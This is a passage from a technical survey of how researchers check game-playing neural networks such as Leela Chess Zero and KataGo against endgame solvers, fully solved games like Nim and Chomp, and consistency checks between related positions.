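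Leela's networks have changed considerably since these tests. The 2021 networks were convolutional. Each layer combines information from neighbouring squares, so information needs at least seven layers to travel from one corner of the board to the opposite corner. Newer networks are transformers, which can relate distant squares directly. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reported that the policy of BT4, then its strongest transformer, was nearly 300 Elo stronger than that of its best convolutional network. BT4 probably makes fewer endgame mistakes than the 2021 network, but there appears to be no published tablebase test of it, and Elo gains alone cannot show whether the positions where the older search went wrong still cause errors.

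### Splitting a Go endgame into parts

Chess endgames get simpler as pieces leave the board. In Go the board fills up with stones, so there is no small set of final positions from which to build a comparable table. An exact solution is still possible when safe stones divide the unfinished parts of the board into separate areas, so that a move in one area has no effect on the others. Müller (2000), in *Decomposition Search*, describes a solver for such positions:

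1. Find the stones that nobody can capture and the territory they enclose. The remaining points form separate areas.
2. Search each area on its own, including sequences in which one player moves several times in a row.
3. Score the final positions and combine these scores into a value for the area.
4. Compare how much each available move would improve the position for the player making it. This improvement is the move's incentive.
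5. If one incentive is at least as good as all the others, play that move. Otherwise, search the best candidates together to find the winner.

Step 2 allows consecutive moves by the same player because the opponent may respond elsewhere. For example, suppose a first move by White in an area settles the score at 3 points for White. If Black moves first instead, White can reply and settle the score at 2 points for White. But if White plays elsewhere, a second Black move brings the score to 0. Müller writes the area's value as 0 | −2 || −3. A search that made the players alternate inside the area would miss the outcome of 0, and therefore the threat created by Black's first move.

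Searching each area separately takes far less work than searching the whole board. In Müller's example, his solver searched 21 positions for an area of four points, while an ordinary alpha-beta search of the whole board searched 39. With six areas and 20 points, the solver searched 48 positions and alpha-beta searched 463,941,123. Alpha-beta's work grows exponentially with the size of the whole unfinished part of the board, while the solver's work grows exponentially only with the size of each area. The solver found an optimal sequence of 62 moves for a problem with 29 areas and 89 points in 1.1 seconds. Müller found that alpha-beta becomes impractical with about 15 moves left.

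### KataGo against the solver

In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) used this solver to test KataGo. They started with 22 problems from *Mathematical Go*, a book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. White moves first in each problem and wins by half a point with perfect play. A second set contained the same problems with the walls strengthened so the solver could verify that the walls were safe. Two more sets came from games the solver played from the strengthened problems and from reduced versions of the 29-area problem.

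KataGo's moves can vary from one run to the next, so Husna and Müller averaged five runs. These are the shares of correct moves:

| Set | Positions | Weak, policy | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, policy | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Strengthened problems | 22 | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from solver games | 126 | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
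| Reduced 29-area problem | 371 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The two harder sets typically have only one or two winning moves per position, while many positions in the other sets have between four and ten. The solver games also leave fewer open points as they go on. In Go, a move counts as correct if it is one of the solver's optimal moves, and a wrong move by the losing side may only increase the margin of defeat. Some of the errors in the larger sets therefore don't change who wins.

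The number of winning moves matters because KataGo often won without choosing the move with the best incentive. In 125 positions from the solver games where one incentive was at least as good as all others, the strong network with 100 visits chose an optimal move 97.6% of the time but a best-incentive move only 85%. In the reduced versions of the 29-area problem, the figures were 100% and 73.8%. KataGo could rank the moves imprecisely and still win when several moves were good enough, but the same imprecision loses the game when only one move wins.

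More search improved accuracy less steadily than in chess. Husna and Müller doubled the search limit ten times, from 100 to 102,400 visits. The weak network improved throughout but reached only about 60% on the two hard sets. The strong network's accuracy rose at first and then fell. Husna and Müller suggest that some of its correct answers were partly luck. Each hard set has only 22 problems, so one changed answer moves the result by 4.5 percentage points. Small fluctuations therefore mean little, and the search histories of individual problems are better evidence.

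In one of the original problems, the only winning move is at K1 (column K, row 1). KataGo's policy gave this move a probability of about 10%, and gave three losing moves 35%, 17% and 11%. As the search grew, KataGo switched among these three, and after 25,600 visits almost all further visits went to one of them, F11. It had not found K1 after more than 200,000 visits. It estimated White's chance of winning at 30–34%, although White can force a win. In the strengthened 29-area problem, KataGo first found a winning move at about 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one. It rated all the candidate moves in this problem highly, including the losing ones.

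In both positions, KataGo's search had enough visits to explore every candidate move, but its values did not separate the winning moves from the losing ones. The chess searches eventually reached positions that Leela's network evaluated with confidence, such as those after the capture of a queen. In these Go endgames, the result depends on a half-point difference in the total over many small areas, and the search may not reach the end of enough lines to determine it.

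### Long corridors

Some of KataGo's errors occurred in simple endgames with long corridors. A corridor is a row of empty points between one player's safe stones, closed at one end and open to the opponent at the other. The arithmetic of corridors explains why moves in long ones are easy to confuse.

Suppose Black owns the walls of a corridor n points long. If Black blocks the entrance, n − 1 points of territory remain. If White pushes in, the corridor becomes one point shorter. Let m(n) be the average of these two outcomes:

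m(n) = [(n − 1) + m(n − 1)] / 2, with m(1) = 0

The gain from a move is the difference between its outcome and this average:

g(n) = (n − 1) − m(n) = 1 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹

The gain is 1/2 point for a corridor of two points, 3/4 for three, 7/8 for four and 15/16 for five. The gains for corridors of five and six points differ by only 1/32 of a point, but that difference can still determine who gets the last useful move, which can decide a game that perfect play would win by half a point.

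Husna and Müller conclude that the network had not learned the correct relative values of these moves. It often preferred a simple capture that was worth slightly less. Such errors would be hard to notice in ordinary games, where the winning margin is often larger than the fraction of a point they lose.

Husna and Müller also tested how often such errors lost a winning endgame. KataGo played White against the solver from positions that White could win. It won 109 of the 120 games (90.8%) that started from positions in the solver games, and every game that started from the reduced 29-area problem. Husna and Müller report that KataGo used 500 visits a move, but Haque and colleagues give 100 for the same match, so the amount of search is uncertain.

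The 90.8% is compatible with the much higher accuracy on single moves because one mistake is enough to lose. If a player has a 1.7% chance of making a mistake on each move, independent of its other moves, the chance of at least one mistake in six moves is about 10%.

### How far simplified endgames represent the full game

A tablebase test weights all positions equally, so its error rate may differ from the error rate in endgames from real games. In the forum discussion *Tablebase suggestion*, syzygy (2026) pointed out that the more pieces a random position has, the more likely its best move is to be a capture that wins material. In real games, pieces generally defend each other. A random eight-piece position could therefore be easier than a typical one from a game, even though the endgame itself is more complex.

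Extrapolating to a full board is harder still, because the results could be biased in either direction. With fewer pieces, lines are shorter and search can reach a clear result more easily, so the endgame figures could overstate accuracy. But the Go problems often have only one move that preserves the true result, while an ordinary middlegame position may have many, so KataGo's low scores on the problems could understate how well it plays in typical games.

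Müller discusses whether solvable Go endgames are really Go. They contain realistic local situations and require the calculation that matters in real endgames. However, their areas are completely independent, they contain almost no ko, and all territories are safe. In a real game, players often have to count small gains while fights elsewhere are still undecided.

The endgame test cannot detect errors in judging whether a large surrounded group will survive, because the solver needs safe territories with walls that nobody can capture. The trained adversary that beat KataGo in almost every game exploited this kind of error, so a network could solve all 22 endgame problems and still lose to that adversary.

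## Checking play in fully solved games

Endgame oracles cover only the last part of a chess or Go game. Some smaller games have oracles for every position, so a tester can follow a program from its first move and see where its mistakes begin. Researchers have done this with Nim, Chomp and Connect Four. Nim and Chomp are useful test cases because a small change to a position can change which player wins under perfect play.

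### Nim, Chomp and Grundy numbers

Nim starts with several heaps of counters. On each turn, a player removes one or more counters from a single heap. Whoever takes the last counter wins.

Chomp starts with a rectangular grid of squares. Players take turns picking a square and removing everything in the rectangle from that square to the grid's bottom-right corner. The top-left square is poisoned, and the player who has to take it loses.

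Both are impartial games, which means that the two players have the same legal moves in any position. Every position in such a game has a Grundy number, the smallest non-negative integer that is not the Grundy number of any position one move away. A position with no moves left has the number 0. In Chomp, this is the position with only the poisoned square. Two small Nim heaps show how the calculation works:

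| Heaps | Grundy numbers one move away | Grundy number | Player to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | Loses |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Wins |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 2 | Wins |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | Loses |
| 1 and 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 3 | Wins |

The player to move loses exactly when the number is 0. No move leads from one zero position to another, but every other position has at least one move to a zero position. With heaps of 1 and 2, the player reaches a zero position by taking one counter from the larger heap.

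Nim also has a shortcut, the nim-sum. Write the heap sizes in binary and put a 1 under each column that contains an odd number of ones:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In this three-heap Nim position, the nim-sum, which equals the Grundy number, is not zero, so the player to move can force a win. Taking one counter from any heap makes the nim-sum zero and leaves the opponent in a lost position. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for Chomp, so a computer has to work out its Grundy numbers position by position.

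### Small changes that reverse the result

The nim-sum depends on parity, that is, on whether each column has an odd or even number of 1s when the heap sizes are written in binary. Heaps of 2, 5 and 7 have a nim-sum of 0, so the player to move loses. Adding or removing counters in any single heap makes at least one column odd, so the player to move can win.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, point out that a partial view of a Nim position can be worthless. If every heap contains one counter, the player to move wins when the number of heaps is odd, so someone who cannot see whether there is one more heap has no information about who will win. In chess or Go, seeing most of the board usually gives some idea of who is ahead.

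In Nim, positions that differ by one counter can have opposite results. This is a problem for a neural network, which tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. Boards that look quite different can also have the same result, as Queen Mary University of London's *NIM* explains.

### AlphaZero's method on Nim

Zhou and Riis trained a program on Nim with AlphaZero's method, using a small recurrent network that reads the heaps one after another. They ran about 500 rounds of training on each of three boards and checked the network's value against the nim-sum, counting it as correct if it was positive in a won position and negative in a lost one.

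| Starting heaps | Positions | Visits per move | Correct values | Positions that are won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| The same and 11 | 46,080 | 60 | Just over 60% | 92.5% |
| The same, 11 and 13 | 645,120 | 100 | About 50% | 93.6% |

Always answering "won" would also score 90% on the five-heap board, as the last column, which follows from the nim-sum, shows. The five-heap value is therefore less impressive than it looks beside a coin toss, the comparison Zhou and Riis use. The policy's accuracy is better evidence. Its most probable move was a winning one much more often than a random move on five heaps, but hardly more often on seven.

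The program's Elo rating against its own earlier versions still rose on all three boards, and on the seven-heap board it levelled off only after about 420 rounds. The program's policy had learned almost nothing about which moves win, but a tester who looked only at the rating would have seen steady progress.

More search did not always help. In a position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the last heap. The policy assigned a probability of 97.4% to taking eight. After 4.2 million visits, the search had visited the winning move about nine times (0.00021%). The network must have undervalued the position after the winning move, because a good value would have made the search visit it more often.

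In a six-heap Nim position, the four moves the policy rated highest all lost, but it gave none of them a probability above 47.4%. The search found the only winning move by 65,536 visits and gave it 99.1% of 4.2 million visits. In the starting position of the seven-heap game, the policy was almost uniform and the values were close to zero. Three of the 49 legal moves there win, according to the nim-sum. Two of these received 1.15% and 0.65% of 4.2 million visits, less than the roughly 2% each would get from an even split.

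Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to isolate the cause. In the first, they replaced the network with tables that stored a separate policy and value for every five-heap position. The policy table reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice that of the network, while the values were about equally accurate. The training method could therefore find many winning moves that the network failed to learn. However, a table cannot generalize to positions not seen in training, so it does not solve the problem for large boards.

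In the second game, each player could take counters only from their own heaps. The network learned to play this game correctly within ten rounds. Zhou and Riis see this as evidence that parity causes the difficulty, but the comparison is weaker than it seems, because the best move in the modified game is always to take a single counter, so the network needs very little information about the position.

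### A chess position built like Nim

Zhou and Riis also looked for parity problems in chess, using one of Leela's large convolutional networks. They composed a position with pawns on the left and right sides of the board. Whoever has to move first on the right loses, so both players want to make the last safe pawn move on the left. The pawns on the left behave much like two small Nim heaps from which a player may take one or two counters.

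| White's pawn move | Result for White | Policy | Value after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| a2 to a4 | Loss | 50.4% | −0.632 |
| c3 to c4 | Win | 20.7% | 0.806 |

The policy ranked the losing move above the winning one, but the value estimates were correct, and the search chose the winning move after three visits. Although the example doesn't show a mistake in Leela's play with search, it shows that a strong chess network can rank moves wrongly when the result depends on who runs out of moves.

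Another of Zhou and Riis's positions, from a game between Leela and Stockfish, shows a more serious failure. White could force checkmate in five moves, starting with a rook move to c2. The policy gave 35.9% to a rook check and 16.5% to the winning move, and Leela had not found the mate after more than a million visits. Zhou and Riis present this failure as a blind spot, but nothing in the position connects it to parity.

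### Giving the network earlier positions

A player can follow a winning strategy in Nim without computing the whole nim-sum on every turn. Suppose the opponent faces heaps of 2, 5 and 7, whose nim-sum is 0, and reduces the 7 to 3. In binary, 111 becomes 011, so only the fours column changes. The winning reply changes the same column again by reducing the 5 to 1. This leaves heaps of 2, 1 and 3, whose nim-sum is again 0.

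*Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks* (Riis, 2024) proposes giving a Nim-playing network the previous position as well as the current one. The network can then find the heap that changed and reply to that change, instead of combining information from every heap.

Riis supports the idea with a theorem about networks that have a fixed number of layers, limited numerical precision and a size that grows only polynomially with the board. Such networks belong to AC⁰, a class of simple logic circuits that cannot compute parity for inputs of unlimited length. If they see only the current position, they cannot play every Nim position correctly on ever larger boards. The theorem does not rule out success on a board of a given size, and Riis notes that a network of exponential size could compute any such function. The failures on seven heaps are therefore evidence about which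 networks training finds, and do not show that no network could play correctly.

Riis later tested the proposal on Nim with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters. He built a million examples in four steps:

1. Draw a random won position.
2. Make a winning move, which brings the nim-sum to 0.
3. Make a random legal move for the opponent.
4. Label the resulting position with all of its winning moves.

A network that received only the final position chose a winning move about 8% of the time, close to chance, even though every label was correct. A network that also received the position before the random move stayed near 54% for a while, then exceeded 99.99%. Riis attributes the plateau to a slight imbalance in the data. The last column of the nim-sum was odd in 53.6% of the examples, so the network could do fairly well by assuming it always was.

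The near-perfect score applies to a favourable case, because the earlier position in every example had a nim-sum of 0. With any other nim-sum, matching the opponent's change would only have restored that nim-sum and left the opponent in a winning position. When Riis let the networks play each other without search from random starting positions, those given two positions won only 596 of 1,000 games. With a search of 200 visits a move, they won 159 of 200. These matches included networks saved early in training, which also lowered the result. The experiment used correct labels throughout, and Riis acknowledges that learning the same rule from wins and losses is harder.

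### Connect Four and Chomp, move by move

Kong and colleagues trained programs with AlphaZero's method on Connect Four and on Chomp boards of 9 × 10 and 10 × 11. They trained each version three times with different random seeds, had the final networks play 60 games against themselves, and compared the moves with an oracle. For each version they measured:

- the match rate, which is the share of turns on which the program chose a move that the oracle rates best;
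- the first error, which is the turn of the first move that does not match, counting the opening move as turn 0;
- the number of perfect games, in which every move matches.

The Chomp oracle computes Grundy numbers recursively and stores them. It rates a move as best if the resulting position has Grundy number 0. Lost positions have no such move and do not count towards the match rate, so every mismatch in Chomp turns a win into a loss.

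The Connect Four solver applies a stricter standard, because it ranks quick wins above slow ones and slow losses above quick ones. It scores an immediate win as (43 − m)/2, where m is the number of discs already on the board, and scores any other move as minus the opponent's best score afterwards. Kong and colleagues print the solver's scores for one game by the ordinary program. That game had 8 mismatches in 39 turns, but only 5 changed the true result, so the match rate overstates the number of mistakes by more than half.

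The next table compares ordinary training with two variants. One gives the network the three most recent positions, as Riis proposed. The other adds labels from the oracle during training. The last column shows the result on positions that Kong and colleagues reached by random moves.

| Game and training | Perfect games | Match rate | Average first error | Random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
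| Connect Four, ordinary | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 0.9 | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four, oracle labels | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 5.3 | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp 9 × 10, ordinary | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 0 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp 9 × 10, three positions | 0 of 60 | 48.3% | 0 | 6 of 34 |
| Chomp 9 × 10, oracle labels | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 11.9 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp 10 × 11, ordinary | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 0 | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp 10 × 11, three positions | 0 of 60 | 46.3% | 0 | 10 of 35 |
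| Chomp 10 × 11, oracle labels | 60 of 60 | 100% | None | 29 of 35 |

With ordinary training, the program got the opening move wrong in every Chomp game on these boards. Its mistakes came mostly while the board was still large, a pattern that an average over the whole game hides. In one printed game on the 10 × 11 board, it missed the winning move on the first three turns, then found a winning move on all ten later turns where one existed.

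The printed games that the same method produced on 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 boards were flawless. Square Chomp has an easy winning strategy. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves a row and a column of equal length. The first player then copies each of the opponent's moves in the other line. The two lines are in effect equal Nim heaps. This strategy does not work on a 9 × 10 board, although its shape is only slightly different, so success on square boards was weak evidence that the program understood Chomp.

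Giving the network earlier positions did not help in Chomp and seems to have hurt performance on the smaller board. Kong and colleagues point out that a Nim move changes one heap, while a Chomp move can remove a large block and change which moves are available across the board. The previous position therefore doesn't reveal a simple reply.

### Training with oracle labels

Oracle labels had a much larger effect. Kong and colleagues kept the search and the value targets as they were and added a term to the training loss:

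total loss = policy loss + value loss − λ Σ q log p

Here p is the policy's probability for a move, λ sets the weight of the new term, and q divides almost all of the probability equally among the moves that the oracle rates best. The network still learns from its own games, but in labelled positions the new term also pushes it towards the correct moves.

On the 10 × 11 board, this version matched the oracle on all 793 turns that had a winning move. The ordinary version had the same network design and the same 800 visits per move, so neither can explain its mistakes in these games. It more likely made them because it learned from its own search's choices and the results of self-play.

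The program did not play perfectly from every position, as it had in these games. From random positions on the same board, it chose a winning move in 29 of 35 cases. The Clopper-Pearson interval for that share is about 66% to 93%, so the program almost certainly makes mistakes in a noticeable fraction of such positions. Zhou and Riis call a program that wins from the usual starting position a champion and one that plays every reachable position correctly an expert. The 10 × 11 program was a champion in these 60 games but not an expert. Correct play by the first player limits the game to a small part of the possible positions, and the program may have had little practice outside it.

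The results were the opposite on the 9 × 10 board. The program made a mistake in 26 of its 60 full games but found a winning move in all 34 random positions. A tester who used only one of these checks would have called one of the programs perfect.

In Connect Four, the labels improved the match rate and delayed the first error, but still produced no perfect games. Kong and colleagues suggest that a correct Chomp move often removes much of the board and simplifies what follows, while a Connect Four player has up to seven plausible moves for most of the game.

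### How unpunished mistakes get into the training data

The printed Connect Four game also shows how self-play can teach a network something false. The first player opened with a losing move and was in a lost position on five later turns. The opponent twice turned a win into a draw and later turned a draw into a loss, so the first player won. If this had been a training game, the program would have stored an outcome of +1 for five positions whose true result is −1.

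Kong and colleagues counted how often a player who was in a lost position went on to win:

| Game | Ordinary training | Oracle labels |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 117 of 814 (14.4%) | 150 of 863 (17.4%) |
| Chomp 9 × 10 | 15 of 487 (3.1%) | 149 of 1,065 (14.0%) |
| Chomp 10 × 11 | 21 of 484 (4.3%) | 0 of 793 |

If 14.4% of lost positions end in wins and the rest in losses, their average outcome is 0.144 − 0.856 = −0.71, not −1. Draws would raise the average further. Such errors also reach the policy through the search. These counts come from games between fully trained networks. Wrong outcomes are probably more common earlier in training, when the program plays worse.

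On the 9 × 10 board, oracle labels greatly improved play but also raised the share of lost positions that end in wins. The timing of the mistakes probably explains this. With ordinary training, the first player gives away the win on the opening move, before the opponent has been in a lost position. With oracle labels, the first mistake in an imperfect game comes around turn 12, after the opponent has been in a lost position about six times. If the opponent then wins, all six positions receive the wrong outcome. This fits the count of 149 positions in 26 imperfect games, or 5.7 per game. The share therefore measures wrong training outcomes, but it is a poor measure of how well a program plays.

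Wrong outcome labels are especially harmful when the result depends on parity. Zhou and Riis cite their own earlier experiments, in which a network trained with a modest share of wrong labels could only guess the parity of moderately long bit strings. Even with correct labels, a network can fail, as Riis's single-position network did on 20-heap Nim.

### From small solved games to chess and Go

These programs trained on a much smaller scale than KataGo. Each Chomp program played 7,000 training games, while KataGo's main run produced 4.2 million. Longer training or larger networks might remove some of the errors. Kong and colleagues did not vary the amount of search, the network design or the weight of the oracle term, and they tested only the final networks, so their results do not show how much each of these matters. Zhou and Riis say they did not set out to prove that AlphaZero's method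 cannot master Nim.

The samples could have been much larger. With three seeds per version, one unusual training run can shift the result considerably, and 34 to 56 random positions give only rough error rates. Sampling was unnecessary for Chomp. Each row of a Chomp position is at most as long as the row above it, so a 10 × 11 board allows only 352,716 shapes. The oracle already has to evaluate all of them to find the Grundy number of the starting position. Kong and colleagues could therefore have tested every won position and obtained an exact error rate, as Haque and colleagues did for chess endgames.

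Error rates in Nim or Chomp do not predict error rates in chess or Go, where a small change to the position usually does not change the result, so a network can learn a lot from similar positions. The risk of error is greater in the parts of those games where similar positions can have different results. One example is zugzwang in chess, where a player loses only because they have to move. Another is the Go endgames that KataGo misplayed, which closely resemble Nim because they also consist of separate areas whose exact values together decide who wins.

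## Checking that related positions get matching evaluations

Nobody can look up the true result of a chess middlegame or a position on a full Go board, but a tester can still find errors by comparing the program's evaluations of related positions. If two positions must have the same true result and the program evaluates them differently, at least one of the evaluations is wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

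The size of the disagreement gives a minimum size for the error. If t is the shared true result and v₁ and v₂ are the two evaluations, then

|v₁ − t| + |v₂ − t| ≥ |v₁ − v₂|

If a program gives different evaluations to two positions that should have the same value, at least one evaluation is off by at least half the difference. For example, if it rates a position at 0.6 and its mirror image at −0.2, one rating is off by at least 0.4, whether the true result is a win, a draw or a loss.

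### A method from software testing

A consistency check combines a relation P between inputs with a relation Q between outputs. Whenever P holds for some inputs, Q must hold for their correct outputs. The tester runs the program on inputs that satisfy P, and if the outputs break Q, at least one of them is wrong.

Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed it for programs whose answers are hard to verify, such as one that finds the shortest route through a network. If the program gives a distance of 34 from point c to point a, checking that no shorter route exists may take as much work as solving the problem again. But if every road runs both ways, the distance from a to c must also be 34, and the distances from c to any stop on the shortest route and from that stop to a must add up to 34. In their example, running the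 program on these other pairs of points exposes a bug that replaces stored distances with longer ones.

### Four checks on Leela

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, by Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr, applies the method to Leela Chess Zero with four checks:

- **Forced move.** If a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change the true result.
- **Rotated or reflected board.** Without pawns or castling rights, the orientation of a chessboard makes no difference. Three rotations and four reflections leave the true result unchanged.
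- **Swapped colours.** White gets Black's set-up and Black gets White's, and the turn passes to the other colour. The player to move has the same prospects as before.
- **Recommended move.** Playing the move that Leela considers best should leave the evaluation almost unchanged.

The last check compares Leela's ratings before and after its recommended move. Leela's rating of a position is its rating of the best move it found, so both ratings estimate the position after the move. They should therefore agree even if the move is a mistake that changes the result. Only the sign should change, because Leela rates each position from the side of the player to move. Fluri and colleagues disregard small differences, because uncertainty naturally shrinks as the end of the game approaches.

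They ran three of the checks on 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. Pawnless positions are rare in such games, so for the board check they generated 200,000 random ones in which both sides had the same four pieces. Leela used 400 visits per position, with settings that made repeated searches give nearly the same evaluation, so the differences are not due to chance. The table shows how often evaluations on the scale from −1 to +1 differed by more than a given amount.

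| Check | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| Swapped colours | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | 0% |

Large differences are rare. For the recommended move, they occurred in 0.03% of 400,000 positions from real games, or about 120 positions, and in each of these one evaluation was off by at least 0.25.

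The rows are not directly comparable, because the board check uses unusual positions and reports the largest difference across seven transformations, which gives each position seven chances to fail. The low rate for swapped colours is probably due largely to the input format. Like AlphaZero's network, Leela's receives the board from the perspective of the player to move, so a position and its colour-swapped version produce nearly the same input. Passing this check is therefore weak evidence of what the network has learned.

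### From 68% to 0% in one move

One failure comes from a master game. With Black to move, Leela recommended moving the rook to e8 and estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%. After the move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move lets White force mate.

The percentages come from two numbers that the search produces for each move, the expected result q and the probability of a draw d:

chance of winning = (q + 1 − d) / 2

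If Black has a 68% chance of winning and d is the probability of a draw, Black's evaluation q is 0.36 + d. Since d can be at most 0.32, q was between 0.36 and 0.68. If White's mate is certain, the correct evaluation for Black after the move is −1, so the two evaluations differ by at least 1.36, more than the difference between a draw and a win.

Most inconsistencies don't show which rating is wrong. A tablebase could identify the wrong one for positions with up to seven pieces, but even the pawnless boards in this study have eight. Here the mate shows that the 68% rating was wrong.

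The likely cause is how the search divides its visits. In the first search, 400 visits had to cover Black's candidate moves and White's replies to each of them. If the policy gave White's strongest reply a low probability, the search would have visited it rarely or never. In the search after the rook move, White's reply was the first decision, so all 400 visits went to exploring White's options. Fluri and colleagues call the rook move a blunder, but it is a mistake in the sense used here only if Black had another move that avoided defeat, which the check cannot determine.

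### More search and bred positions

Deeper search should reduce such failures, and it does, but slowly. Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with different numbers of visits:

| Visits | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 1.0% | 0.06% | < 0.01% |
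| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% | < 0.01% |

Increasing the search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 visits, reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. On logarithmic axes, the number of failures falls in nearly a straight line as visits increase. If the line continued, reducing failures a hundredfold would take about 160 to 6,000 times as many visits.

Search was more effective in the four-piece endgames that Haque and colleagues checked against a tablebase. Increasing the search from 400 to 1,600 visits cut the strong network's mistakes there by a factor of eight. In the middlegame positions, the same increase cut differences above 0.25 by a factor of about three. The two studies count different things, but a middlegame search is also much less likely to reach positions whose result is clear.

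Random positions are an inefficient place to look for large failures, so Fluri and colleagues also bred positions with a genetic algorithm:

1. Generate 1,000 random pawnless boards.
2. Score each board by how much Leela's evaluation changes when the board turns by 180°.
3. Select boards with high scores, pair them up and exchange some pieces between the two boards in each pair.
4. Change each new board slightly, for example by moving a piece to an empty square.
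5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for up to 20 generations, then start again with new random boards.

They stopped after 50,000 boards and ran the whole procedure three times, with 1,600 visits per evaluation. The first row shows a random search of the same size.

| Search | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.0% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Bred, first run | 8.9% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.09% |
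| Bred, second run | 8.8% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Bred, third run | 8.5% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.08% |

Fluri and colleagues report a gain of up to nine times as many failures, which matches the last column of the first run. The gain was even larger in the second run, but the random search found only about five differences above 0.75, so any ratio based on them is rough.

Breeding found fewer small differences than random search. Breeding tested only one rotation, which could explain part of the gap if the random-search figures use the largest difference across all seven transformations, as in the main experiment. Bred boards also descend from one another, so a hundred large failures may represent only a few distinct weaknesses.

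### Stockfish and the question of what counts as a fault

The same four checks work on any chess program. Fluri and colleagues tested Stockfish 15.1, which can evaluate positions with either a small neural network or hand-written rules. They gave each version enough search to score about half the points against Leela with 400 visits. The network version needed 81,000 positions per search, and the hand-written version needed about 4.1 million (another passage of the paper gives 1.4 million). The table shows how often the evaluations of related positions differed by more than 0.5.

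| Check | Network, 81,000 | Hand-written, 4.1 million | Hand-written, 81,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 1.8% | 0.4% | 6.9% |
| Recommended move | 1.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Forced move | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Swapped colours | 0.9% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

These rates are much higher than Leela's, partly because Stockfish rates a large enough advantage as a certain win, which stretches the differences. The comparison between the Stockfish versions is more useful. The version with hand-written rules has the weaker evaluation, yet it was more consistent when it searched about 50 times as many positions. With equal search, it lost this advantage and did far worse on rotated boards. Consistency at equal playing strength therefore seems to depend more on the amount of search than on the quality of the evaluation.

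Other researchers have asked whether such inconsistencies are faults. In *Metamorphic Testing of an Artificially Intelligent Chess Game*, Liaqat, Sindhu and Siddiqui (2020) planted bugs in an open-source chess program. Their checks revealed 71% of the bugs, including some that perft, a standard test that counts the legal continuations from a position, had missed. In *Metamorphic testing of chess engines*, Méndez and colleagues (2023) tested Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions, without planting bugs. They found deviations for every relation they tried, including one in which Q is an inequality: replacing a piece with a better one should not make its owner's evaluation worse.

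Martin, Khelladi and colleagues reproduced these deviations in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* but disputed what they meant. The original study had searched only 10 plies deep and used many random positions, puzzles and endgames. With swapped colours, 10.5% of evaluations disagreed even under the most tolerant threshold. Searching to 20 plies did not help on the same data, but on 21,000 positions from real games, evaluations of reflected boards then almost never differed from the originals by more than 0.3 of a pawn.

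Martin and colleagues traced many of the differences to the order in which Stockfish considers moves. Reflecting the board changes this order, which can change the lines that the alpha-beta search skips. When they modified Stockfish to consider corresponding moves in the same order, the difference at 10 plies disappeared in 95% of the affected random positions and in about two thirds of those from real games. At 20 plies, the change eliminated only 5–10% of the differences, though it reduced about half of them to less than 0.4 of a pawn.

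Martin and colleagues conclude that this behaviour is "not a bug, but a feature" of the search. The code does work as intended, but its evaluations can still be wrong. In one position from a game by Magnus Carlsen, Stockfish gave White an advantage of 0.66 pawns at 20 plies. With the colours swapped, it gave Black an advantage of 2.17. The two evaluations agreed reasonably well at every depth from 12 to 19 plies and again from 25 to 30. A player who stopped the search at 20 plies could have mistaken a slight advantage for a decisive one, or the reverse.

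### Comparing policy with value

A tester can also compare a program's outputs with each other. A good policy favours moves that lead to positions with high values, but AlphaZero's training loss has no term that penalizes disagreement between the policy and the value estimates.

Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, measure the disagreement in two steps. They first turn the values into move probabilities:

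ρ(a) = e^v(a) / Σ e^v(b)

Here v(a) is the value after move a, seen from the side of the player choosing, and the sum runs over all legal moves b. They then compare ρ with π, the visit shares that the search produces:

D = Σ π(a) × log[π(a) / ρ(a)]

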